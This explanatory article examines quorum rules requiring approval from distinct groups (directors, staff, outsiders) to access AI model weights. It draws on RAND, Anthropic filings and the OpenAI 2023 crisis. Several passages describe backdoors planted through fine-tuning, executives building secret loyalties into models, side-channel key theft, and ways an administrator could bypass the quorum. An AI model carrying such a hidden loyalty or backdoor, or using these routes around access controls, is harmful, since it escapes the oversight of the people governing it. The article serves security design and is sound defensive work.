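# Quorum rules that require approval from distinct groups for access to AI model weights

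## What a group-based quorum is and what it is meant to prevent

A group-based quorum is an access rule that sets how many people must approve a request and which groups they must come from. An AI company could use one to guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It might require three approvals, with at least one from a director, one from an employee and one from somebody outside the company. Some versions also count certain people's approvals more than others. Such a rule should stop a few people who answer to the same boss from taking a powerful model for their own ends. It should also let the company access the weights when it has a good reason, and most of the difficulty of designing one comes from meeting both goals.

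Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, because the weights are nearly all of it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, explains that a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards. The thief could also change the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that organisations holding a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider then no longer bind everyone.

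Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short string of digits, can restore it. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, recommends encrypting model weights and restricting access to authorised personnel. Once a company has done this, controlling who can use the weights mostly means controlling who can use the key. The key is also far easier to smuggle out than the weights. According to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, many experts think a full set of weights is too large to leak through stray electrical or radio signals, but an attacker could obtain a decryption key that way. Unencrypted copies remain exposed, and RAND's list of weak points includes backups, leftover files from training and researchers' forgotten temporary copies.

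A company can divide control of a key among several people in two ways. It can store the key in a system that uses it only after enough named people have approved, but the protection then depends on whoever administers that system. Or it can use secret sharing, which splits the key into shares that are useless until enough of them are combined. In both cases, a keyholder is a person or body whose approval or share counts toward unlocking the weights.

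### The weakness of a plain threshold

The simplest rule for several keyholders is a plain threshold, written m-of-n, in which any m of the n keyholders can open the weights. A set of keyholders that satisfies a rule is a qualified set, and its approvals make up a quorum. A blocking set is a set of keyholders whose refusal or absence makes a quorum impossible. Under a 3-of-9 rule, any three keyholders are a qualified set, and any seven are a blocking set because only two remain.

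A quorum rule can fail through capture, in which a qualified set approves an illegitimate request, or through lockout, in which the company cannot assemble a qualified set to approve a legitimate one.

A threshold rule sets how many people must approve, regardless of who controls them. Suppose a company adopts a 3-of-9 rule and chooses five employees, two directors and two outsiders as keyholders. Although the keyholders come from three groups, any three of the five employees are enough to open the weights, and all five may report, directly or through a manager, to the same chief executive. The chief executive could then get the weights opened by asking three subordinates, without the directors or outsiders hearing of it. Some employees would refuse, but the chief executive can choose which three to ask and controls the pay and prospects of all five.

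Under a 6-of-9 threshold, a quorum can still leave out either the directors or the outsiders entirely, because the five employees need only one more person from either group. A plain threshold would have to be 8-of-9 to guarantee a director and an outsider in every quorum. A group rule can give the same guarantee with three approvals. A group, or constituency, is a class of keyholders that the rule treats as separate, and a group floor is the minimum number of approvals the rule requires from that group.

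| Rule | Number of smallest quorums | Of these, employees only | Smallest blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 84 | 10 | Any 7 people |
| Any 8 of 9 | 9 | 0 | Any 2 people |
| 3 of 9, at least one from each group | 20 | 0 | Both directors, both outsiders, or all 5 employees |

The advantage of the 8-of-9 rule is that a conspirator must win over eight people, whereas under the group rule three well-chosen people can still capture the weights. But the group rule ensures that two of those three do not work for the chief executive, and, unlike the 8-of-9 rule, it does not stop the company whenever any two of the nine are absent. Its drawback compared with 3-of-9 is that two directors on the same flight can cause a lockout, and two outsiders who have quarrelled with the company can cause one on purpose.

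Requiring approval from each group guards against common control only to the extent that the groups answer to different people, so the group labels must be accurate. A chief executive who sits on the board might count as a director, and an outsider who depends on the company's consulting fees for income is not independent of it.

### Theft from outside and seizure from within

A company worried mainly about theft by outsiders would want few keyholders, all of them inside the company. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways of attacking a system that holds model weights, from basic social engineering to a military takeover, and estimated how likely attackers of different strength would be to succeed. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states might have a more than 80 percent chance.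 Among other measures, RAND urged laboratories to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people authorised to access them.

The same reasoning applies to keyholders. Each one is another person an attacker could trick, bribe or threaten, with another phone or laptop to break into. Anthropic lists compromising employees' devices and coercing employees among the attacks it prepares for. An outside keyholder, such as a retired judge, probably has a less secure phone than an engineer whose devices the company manages.

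This argument is weaker than it looks because RAND's advice concerns people who can access the weights, and someone who holds one share of a key cannot do so alone. If the threshold stays at three, adding keyholders gives a thief more possible targets but does not reduce the number the thief must compromise. The additional keyholders still increase the risk, most of all when the company's security staff cannot supervise them.

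The opposite worry is that the company's own leaders will take the weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out this worry most fully. It argues that a small group or even one person could use very capable AI to seize control of a state, and that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. On information security, it concludes that the most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives, and that protective measures must be "robust to even the most senior insiders".

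Executives may already have the permissions they need to misuse a model, or they can use their authority to demand them. A demand for exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity would look like ordinary management. With those permissions, an executive could use a model that has no guardrails, or build a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A chief executive could direct AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models would build the same loyalty into the systems they helped to design.

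The other part of the case is that staff may lose their power to refuse. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to remove much of that dependence, because a leader could replace staff with systems loyal to the leader alone. In the example above, the five employees' refusal matters because the company needs them, and it will matter less as machines take over their work. This is a reason to give some of the keys to people whose position does not depend on being useful to the chief executive.

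The argument is a forecast, and the paper states that the dangers it describes depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the proposed safeguards, but argues that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they got the chance, and that other powerful people who benefit from a safeguard would resist its removal. This seems right, though limited, and it favours keyholders from outside the management chain, who would at least notice if somebody tried to abolish their role.

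The paper mentions "multi-party permissions" as one way to restrict access to guardrail-free models, alongside interfaces that log and monitor use and the more radical option of never training such models. It does not design a quorum, and that passage does not say who the parties should be. But the group requirement follows from the paper's premise that safeguards must be robust to senior insiders, since two approvers who both report to the suspect executive would not meet that standard. Elsewhere the paper calls for strong independent boards and for employees to keep influence over development, which suggests the board and employees as possible groups.

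Many security measures could slow research or create legal risk. Technical staff constantly fine-tune models (train an existing model further to adjust it), and any fine-tuning run could produce a version that violates the company's rules. Requiring a quorum to use the key therefore cannot solve the problem unless the company also decides which operations need a quorum.

Seizure and theft therefore call for different keyholders. A director whom the chief executive cannot dismiss is a strong safeguard against seizure, but an easy target for thieves if they use an unmanaged phone. A vetted security engineer on a company laptop is hard to hack but easy for superiors to order around. Group floors are meant to provide some protection against both dangers from one set of keyholders, but each floor adds another way to be locked out.

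### What laboratories and standards require of approvers

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and compared it to a vault that two people with two keys must open together. No employee would have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business justification. Because the approver is a coworker, both people would belong to the same group.

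By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this for model weights. It says that an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request, and that the permission then expires automatically. Anthropic does not name a group that the second party must come from. It says the system makes a single compromised user account less likely to expose the weights. In its announcement, Anthropic listed the measure among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

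Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, the standard that these controls serve, excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. The standard therefore doesn't cover threats from anyone entitled to file a request under the two-party system, including two such employees acting together or one acting on an executive's orders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company kept sophisticated insiders out of scope because defending against them would take security investments beyond those it had made. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does include preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among its aims.

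Evidence about the industry as a whole is more general. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a generic laboratory, based partly on public material from Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed it had a mix of controls, possibly including multi-party access, but did not specify who the parties would be. They warned against reading the model as a description of any real company. They also found that public documents do not identify who is responsible for access policy, though they acknowledged that the companies may have such people.

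A lack of published detail is weak evidence that a company has no group-based quorum. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report to regulators, in confidence, their multi-party authorisation for sensitive operations and the approximate number of people with access to weights. They recommend confidentiality because the details could help a malicious insider. A company that did require approval from several groups might have good reason not to publish that.

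In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, each a set of measures meant to stop one category of attacker. They range from basic protection against amateurs to advanced network isolation against the most capable states. RAND judged then that laboratories had not widely implemented any of its priority measures, though all were feasible within about a year. Those measures included insider-threat programmes, but RAND's summary of them contains no requirement that approvers come from different groups. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the name of RAND's top level for a security posture that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

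The latest addition is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026). It contains 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and RAND designed them for companies to adopt in stages over six to 12 months. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible and are meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. Because they cover insiders, they are more relevant to a quorum than a standard directed only at hackers. RAND's abstract does not specify whether approvers must belong to different groups. Defending against insiders does not by itself require this, since a company can screen and monitor its staff and log their activity while leaving every approval inside one chain of command.

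RAND also recommends role-based controls, under which a person's job determines whether they may have access to the weights. These controls do not amount to a group-based quorum, because a company can follow the recommendation fully and still let two people in the same role, under the same manager, approve each other's requests.

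## Which actions on the weights should need a quorum

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights in the memory of many servers, and loads them again whenever it adds servers to meet demand or restarts one. Nine keyholders cannot approve every load. If a rule made them try, they would soon approve requests without reading them, or an engineer would keep a decrypted copy to keep the service running. The quorum therefore has to cover a short list of decisions, and software has to handle the rest.

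Whether an operation belongs on that list depends mostly on how often it comes up and whether the company could undo a bad approval. The frequencies below are rough estimates for a large laboratory, not published figures.

| Operation | Likely frequency | What abuse would allow | Does a quorum fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights for normal service | Many times a day | Little, if the server runs approved software | No, software can check each load |
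| Exporting a plain copy | A few times a year at most | Permanent use of the model outside every control | Yes, for each export |
| Opening a cold backup | Once or twice a year, mostly as a test | The same as an export, if the weights come out unencrypted | Yes, for each opening |
| Running a version without safeguards | Weekly or daily | Unrestricted help with dangerous work | Yes, for the test environment but not each session |
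| Approving new serving software | Weekly or more often | A hidden way to copy the weights off every server | Yes, for the part that handles the weights |
| Adding a data centre | A few times a year | Tampering by whoever runs the machines | Yes, for each site |
| Fine-tuning | Many times a day | A version with weakened safeguards or a secret loyalty | Not for each run, but before wide use |

Export is the clearest case for a quorum, because the keyholders cannot recall a copy once it has left the company. Legitimate exports can usually wait a few days for signatures. The company can also make them rarer by sending the weights encrypted and letting the destination request the key, so that most exports become a decision about whether to add a site.

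A cold backup is an offline copy of the weights, kept in case the company loses the live copies. Handing over the backup's key amounts to exporting the weights, so the keyholders should instead authorise restoring the backup onto particular machines. Some keyholders may be out of reach in an emergency, and a yearly test would show whether a quorum can still assemble.

Researchers need versions without safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. A quorum could approve a test environment for three months, with a list of users and a log, and a colleague could approve each session, as in Anthropic's two-party system. Somebody who abused the environment would get some dangerous answers but would not obtain the weights.

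A quorum is harder to apply to new serving software. Anyone who can change the programs that handle decrypted weights can add code that sends the weights elsewhere, but directors and outsiders cannot usefully review a software update every week. The company can keep the part that touches the weights small and require a quorum only when that part changes. This has limited benefit because the code that runs a model efficiently is large and engineers keep improving it. In practice, the outside keyholders would mostly confirm that competent reviewers had checked the change.

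Fine-tuning happens too often for a quorum to approve each run, and it can do damage that is hard to see. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections but leave its performance intact. According to the same news report, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters.

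A keyholder learns little from watching a finished model answer questions. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking where a model file came from before testing how it behaves, and keyholders could do the same. Staff would fine-tune freely on controlled machines, but a new version would need a quorum's approval before it was used to serve customers or do sensitive internal work. Keyholders would review the record of the data and code that produced the new version.

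### Approving a configuration once

For the routine loads, the quorum can approve a configuration instead of each use. The keyholders sign a policy that lists the software and hardware allowed to have the key, and they act again only when the list changes. A key service, which holds the key, gives it to any server that proves it meets the policy.

This depends on enclaves, protected areas of a processor that hide their memory from the machine's operator and can prove what software they run. The proof, called attestation, is a signed statement containing a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software. If someone alters the software, the measurement changes.

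The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open specification for this process. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on how it runs. The release of a key goes as follows:

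1. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key service, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a server must supply.
2. The custodian sets the key service to accept that particular manifest.
3. A server starts the serving software inside an enclave and asks for the key. The key service replies with a fresh challenge that works only once.
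4. The server's main processor, and its graphics processor (GPU) if the policy requires, produce signed evidence. The evidence ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key belonging to that software.
5. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to trusted hardware, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the evidence is fresh and that the manifest lists the measurement.
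6. If every check passes, the key service encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can read it. An attacker who relays genuine evidence from another machine gets nothing readable.
7. The enclave unlocks the weights and begins serving. It must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if the authorisation lapses it must stop serving and wipe the key.

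Siddique demonstrated the policy check with two requests. The key service released the key to software with the approved measurement and refused a modified version because its measurement was not on the list.

OPAQUE designed the specification for a builder whose model runs on a customer's machines, and Siddique told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer". A company guarding against its own leaders would have to change who signs. The nine keyholders could jointly hold the builder's signing key, so that signing required a quorum's agreement. The custodian's signature would add protection only if the custodian did not answer to the chief executive, which suggests using an outside body.

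A quorum should also have to approve changes to the key service's software and to which manifest it accepts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, a manifest supplied by a server has no authority just because its signatures are valid; the key service must already have accepted it. This is a sound defence against a dishonest server, but it gives great power to whoever chooses the accepted manifest. An administrator who could change that setting or the software could bypass all nine keyholders.

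The evidence that the system works is still thin. The public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip verifying GPU evidence, and Siddique describes them as a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE, which makes the product, says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

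Attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software is safe. Siddique points out that an approved program with an export function can still export the weights, so the value of the quorum's approval depends on how well the software was reviewed. Pogorelec adds that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. Such attacks matter a good deal for a rule aimed at insiders, because a company's leaders can send people into its data centres.

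### Splitting the model or computing on locked weights

In attested key release, the enclave holds the whole model in readable form once it has the key. Researchers have also looked for ways to make every use of a model depend on several parties, so that no single machine ever has all of it.

The simplest method is model splitting, which Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). One party holds some layers of a neural network and another party holds the rest. To run the model, the first party computes its layers and sends the results to the second, which computes the remaining layers. During training, the second party also sends corrections back to the first. Neither party can use the model alone, and splitting it takes little more computation than usual.

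The protection is only as strong as the difficulty of rebuilding the missing layers. The DeepMind team measured this as

hardness = (expected cost of retraining to a given performance) ÷ (original cost of reaching that performance),

using the cheapest retraining method available. A value of 0 means that rebuilding is free, and a value of 1 means that it costs as much as starting again. They assumed an attacker with the full training data and every parameter except the missing ones.

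They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, reset one part of each network to untrained values, and counted the training steps needed to recover. In many settings, full recovery took about 40 percent as many steps as the original training, while lower levels of performance often returned much sooner. The number of missing parameters had little effect. They found no significant difference in difficulty between two versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, that differed about tenfold in size. Game-playing agents were harder to recover because a damaged agent no longer plays well enough to generate useful experience. One agent recovered much more easily when it retrained on stored records of its earlier play.

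The 40 percent figure is an upper bound, since the team tried only a few retraining methods, and they cautioned that real attackers might also have records of earlier computations. The result is also for image classifiers and game-playing models from 2018, and may not carry over to large language models. Even if it did, needing 40 percent of a training run might stop a criminal gang, but a chief executive who controls the training cluster and its data could order the work as an ordinary project.

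Splitting the weights is also a poor way to enforce a group quorum. If each party holds layers that nobody else has, any one of them can prevent the model from being used, whereas a 3-of-9 rule should tolerate absences. The company could give several people copies of each part, but it would then have to arrange the copies so that only combinations of people that meet the quorum held the whole network.

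Stronger methods use cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a company could keep the weights encrypted during use and require several parties' keys to read the output. In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a share of every number and the parties calculate the answer together.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed model splitting, encrypted or divided computation, and enclaves as possible ways to share control of a model. It found little earlier work on splitting for this purpose. It estimated that even the best encrypted methods make computation about 100 times slower, and called for proofs of concept of both approaches.

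The cryptographic methods have since improved a great deal, but not enough for a frontier model. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that the size of the largest models run with conventional cryptographic protection had levelled off at 13 billion parameters. They projected that a model of about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours for each token (a word or part of a word), plus terabytes of communication for a one-time setup. The projection is rough, and they could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems.

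Most of that work also solves a different problem, hiding a customer's prompt from the company running the model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one H100, about 4.5 times faster than an earlier design on the same hardware. Their server holds the weights unencrypted. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, divided the computation between two servers and ran 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the previous best system of its kind. They treat the weights as public by default, although their method can be combined with weights divided into shares. Das and colleagues note that computing with weights in shares adds overhead.

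Another difficulty is that many of these systems, including the one by Ma, Li and Schmid, assume for their security that the parties follow the procedure and do not collude. A group quorum exists because some of its members might break the procedure or collude.

Enclaves have come closer to use since 2024, when *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called shared control through them "hypothetical". The paper raised doubts about whether the H100's protections could reliably prove which chip was running and what data it was processing, and noted that most designs did not extend across several AI chips. It also reported too little independent testing to judge their security.

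Since then, *EnclaveX* (2026) has reported serving an 8-billion-parameter language model inside enclaves on both the main processor and the GPU. It measured no extra delay, but its baseline already ran in the hardware's confidential mode, so the result doesn't show how the delay compares with ordinary serving. This work and OPAQUE's reported hardware runs make the idea more than hypothetical, but neither shows a frontier model running across many GPUs under a policy that several groups have signed. The doubts about independent testing also remain.

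For a model in daily service, attested key release is therefore the only one of these methods that looks practical, and it requires the keyholders to trust the chip makers. A cold backup needs none of these methods, because dividing its key among the keyholders is enough until someone opens it.

### Misuse through ordinary access

An executive may be able to misuse a model without accessing the weights, by using the same internal service as everyone else to run thousands of copies on a hacking campaign or a political plot. A quorum on the weights would not prevent this, so on this view it restricts the wrong kind of access.

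The objection holds for anything the approved configuration permits. The key service checks a server's software when it releases or renews the key, but it has no access to the requests people send to the model. If the keyholders have approved an internal version without safeguards and opened it to all senior staff, an executive can use it without asking anyone.

But the keyholders can refuse to approve such a configuration. Suppose they approve only software that applies the safeguards to every user and records every request. An executive who wants the safeguards off then needs different software, which has a different measurement and gets no key without a quorum, so a director and an outsider would hear of the executive's request. Under ordinary administration, the executive could have asked one engineer to change a setting.

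This works only if the setting is part of the software that the enclave measures. Companies commonly keep the list of authorised users in a separate database, where an administrator with edit access can add the executive without changing any measurement. The serving software could instead accept only lists that a quorum has signed. Collecting signatures would be tiresome for ordinary internal use, where people join and leave every week, but reasonable for the few dozen people who might need a model without safeguards.

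Someone who does not report to the executive also needs to read the records. Otherwise the quorum ensures that misuse is logged, but nobody dares to read the log. Even with an independent reader, an executive can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and the quorum does not prevent this.

A weight quorum would stop an executive with a few obedient subordinates from exporting the weights, opening a backup, swapping the serving software or moving the model to a friendly data centre, provided that no unencrypted copies exist elsewhere and the hardware's security works. These abuses would put the model permanently beyond the company's control. The board can stop an executive from misusing the model through an account by closing the account, if it finds out in time.

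The largest gap is in training, before the keyholders lock the model. Someone could build a secret loyalty into it at that stage, and the keyholders would then be guarding a compromised model. Even after they lock one model, a chief executive who controls the training cluster could order a new one that no quorum covers. To close this gap, the quorum rule has to apply from the first weights that a training run saves.

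## Drawing the groups and writing the rule

How much protection a group floor gives depends on who is in each group, so a company has to decide membership before it chooses how many approvals to require.

### A test for separate groups

A group deserves its own place in the rule if at least some of its members would resist the pressure that sways the other keyholders. The same test shows how many independent people a group contains. Three employees who would all give way to the same threat from the chief executive effectively count as one keyholder.

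A group of n people with a floor of f approvals blocks a request only if at least n − f + 1 members refuse. With three outsiders and a floor of one, all three have to refuse, so an attacker needs to win over only the weakest of them. With a floor of two, two refusals are enough.

Three questions uncover most of the pressure on a keyholder: who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

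| Keyholder | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | A manager, and ultimately the chief executive | The company, often partly in shares | The same managers |
| Executive with a board seat | Whoever elects that seat | The company | The chief executive or the board can end the job; the seat's electors can end the directorship |
| Independent director | Shareholders, a trust or the existing board | The company, usually through a fee | Usually whoever elects the seat |
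| Outsider on a company contract | In practice, the company's managers | The company | The company, by ending the contract |
| Outsider named by another institution | That institution | Ideally that institution | That institution |

Employees fail the test when the threat is the chief executive, but choosing them from different departments helps against a rogue department head. A staff group is still worth having because employees understand what a technical request would do and are harder to hack than outsiders. Requiring a minimum number of staff approvals therefore guards mainly against mistakes, theft and a scheme among directors and outsiders.

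An outsider whom the company pays by the month could lose that income by refusing a request. The company can reduce this pressure by letting another institution appoint the outsider, agreeing the fee for the whole term in advance, and requiring the other groups' consent before dismissing the outsider. An outsider who owns a large holding of the company's shares has much the same financial interest as the staff.

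These questions can miss pressure from a government, which may be able to order every keyholder under its laws to approve. A company that wanted protection against this would need keyholders in another country. If only one of the three outsiders lived abroad and the rule required one outside approval, either of the other two could give it. All three would have to live abroad, or the rule would have to require approval from all three.

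Some people belong to two groups, such as an executive who sits on the board. The rule should count such a person once, in the group most exposed to influence from whoever the rule is meant to restrain, so the executive counts as staff. If the person counted in both groups, one approval would meet both groups' minimums, and two people could satisfy a rule that requires someone from each of three groups.

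### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's leadership crisis shows how pressure can pass from one group to another. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

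Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, and only one of the four directors who had voted him out kept a seat.

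On paper, OpenAI's three outside directors were independent of Altman. They held no shares in the company, and he could not dismiss them. They were still under pressure, because holding out might have left them in control of an organisation with almost no staff. So a company should also ask what each keyholder cares about that a refusal could destroy. An outsider with no duty to the company is less vulnerable to a threat against it than a director who cares about it.

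Almost all the staff acted together. Their motives were probably mixed, since many supported Altman, and the crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter is evidence against treating 700 employees as 700 independent judges, or three staff keyholders as three independent judges. But it concerned Altman's job, and it is not evidence that the same people would have helped him take the weights.

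The case also shows why dual membership matters. Before the dismissal, half the board worked for the company, so under a rule requiring one employee and one director, two executives could have supplied both approvals. Restricting the directors' group to people with no job at the company would have prevented this.

If a share of the key belongs to a board seat, a campaign to replace directors also changes who holds that share. Delaying the transfer of key shares to new directors would give the departing ones time to refuse approval or warn others, but it would also temporarily leave the shares with people who no longer owe the company any duty.

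### Who stands behind Anthropic's directors

Directors of the same company can be chosen by different groups, as at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

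These powers concern corporate votes, and the document does not govern access to the weights. But if a company gives keys to its directors, the groups represented in the quorum depend on who chose those directors. At Anthropic, the trust might have chosen one director and the founders another. In a quorum meant to check the founders, only the director chosen by the trust adds a separate group.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted before the filing, listed who held the board seats. The trust had elected three directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), and a fourth seat it controlled was vacant. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Three keys for independent directors could thus have gone to the trust's three directors, but no one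 would have been left as a backup.

The vacancy also left six directors, so the trust's three could tie with the other three, and loops reports that the chief executive could break ties. A quorum rule should not include a tie-breaking power, because it would give the deciding approval to the person the rule is meant to restrain. The rule should also base its minimums on the total number of seats, filled or not, so that a vacancy cannot lower them.

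Who nominates people matters, as well as who has the final vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This gives an executive a formal part in the company's nominations, though not the trust's power to choose its directors, and is a reason to check how people labelled "independent" were nominated.

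The trustees are possible outside keyholders, and they would pass the test on pay if they are as financially disinterested as Anthropic intends. But they are not fully separate from directors whom the trust can remove, because anyone who gained control of the trust could put pressure on both groups. Making trustees keyholders would also enlarge their role. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects.

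The founders' share works like a small quorum. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven ordinarily decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Shareholder votes need a fallback like this because the company must reach some result, whereas a weight quorum that fails to agree can leave the weights locked.

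Anthropic also gives employees a special class of share that votes on certain limited matters. It excludes the co-founders from that class, which is a clean way to handle people who would otherwise belong to two groups. But the separation may be weak. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, they would have a formal way to do what Altman's supporters did at OpenAI by threatening to resign. A quorum designed around the trust would then depend on the staff staying independent of the founders.

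The groups can also change without anyone editing the quorum rule. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, describes a process that starts when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, the company takes back their special share without payment. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors outside the trust's control. A rule that defined a group as "directors not elected by the trust" would then refer to people with different backers.

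### Six ways to write the rule

Once the groups are settled, the company can write the rule as a sentence and a formula. The formula prevents arguments about what the sentence means, and software needs a rule that is just as exact. The examples below use nine keyholders: three directors, three staff and three outsiders. In the formulas, d, s and o are the numbers of directors, staff and outsiders who approve.

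*Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (Fuji-Hara and Miao, 2023) gives the standard definitions. An access structure is the full list of qualified sets, meaning the sets of people who can open the secret. A qualified set is minimal if removing any one member would disqualify it. The minimal sets determine the whole list, because adding people to a qualified set always leaves it qualified.

In the table, min(d, 2) means the smaller of d and 2, and max(d, s, o) means the largest of the three numbers. A condition in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

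| Rule | Formula | Smallest qualified set | Smallest blocking set | Minimal qualified sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold, for comparison: any five people | d + s + o ≥ 5 | 5 people | Any 5 people | 126 |
| Floors only: at least one person from each group | d ≥ 1, s ≥ 1 and o ≥ 1 | 3 people | 3 people, a whole group | 27 |
| Total with floors: five people, at least one from each group | d + s + o ≥ 5; d, s and o each ≥ 1 | 5 people | 3 people, a whole group | 108 |
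| Total with caps: five approvals, counting at most two from each group | min(d, 2) + min(s, 2) + min(o, 2) ≥ 5 | 5 people | 3 people, a whole group | 81 |
| Not all from one group: any three people from at least two groups | d + s + o ≥ 3 and max(d, s, o) < d + s + o | 3 people | 6 people, two whole groups | 81 |
| Any two of three groups: two people from each of two groups | [d ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 2] + [o ≥ 2] ≥ 2 | 4 people | 4 people, two from each of two groups | 27 |
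| Veto for one group: five people, including two directors | d + s + o ≥ 5 and d ≥ 2 | 5 people | 2 directors | 75 |

The "one from each" rule has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 minimal sets of approvers, because any of the three people in each group can approve. There are 126 ways to pick five people from nine, and 18 of them leave out a whole group, so also requiring at least one person from each group leaves 108.

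The number of minimal sets is a poor measure of safety by itself. Requiring two people from each group also produces 27 minimal sets, but each contains six people, and any two members of one group can block approval. The probability that conspirators or honest keyholders will assemble one of these sets depends on who they are, so the later choice of numbers has to account for that.

A more revealing test is how many other people must agree if the chief executive controls all three employees. The "not all from one group" rule requires only one, so it is a weak defence against an executive. It suits a company mainly worried about a single department acting alone, and approvals under it are the hardest to block. A floor of one approval from each group requires a director and an outsider. The plain threshold also requires two more people, but both can be directors.

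In a dispute like OpenAI's, if the staff backed the chief executive and the directors opposed him, a rule of "any two of three groups" would let the outsiders decide, because neither side could open the weights alone. If each group had a floor instead, the staff and the directors could each block the other. The two-group rule avoids that deadlock, but it lets four people act against the wishes of the other five. It is also symmetrical, because the sets of four that can open the weights are exactly the smallest sets that can block access.

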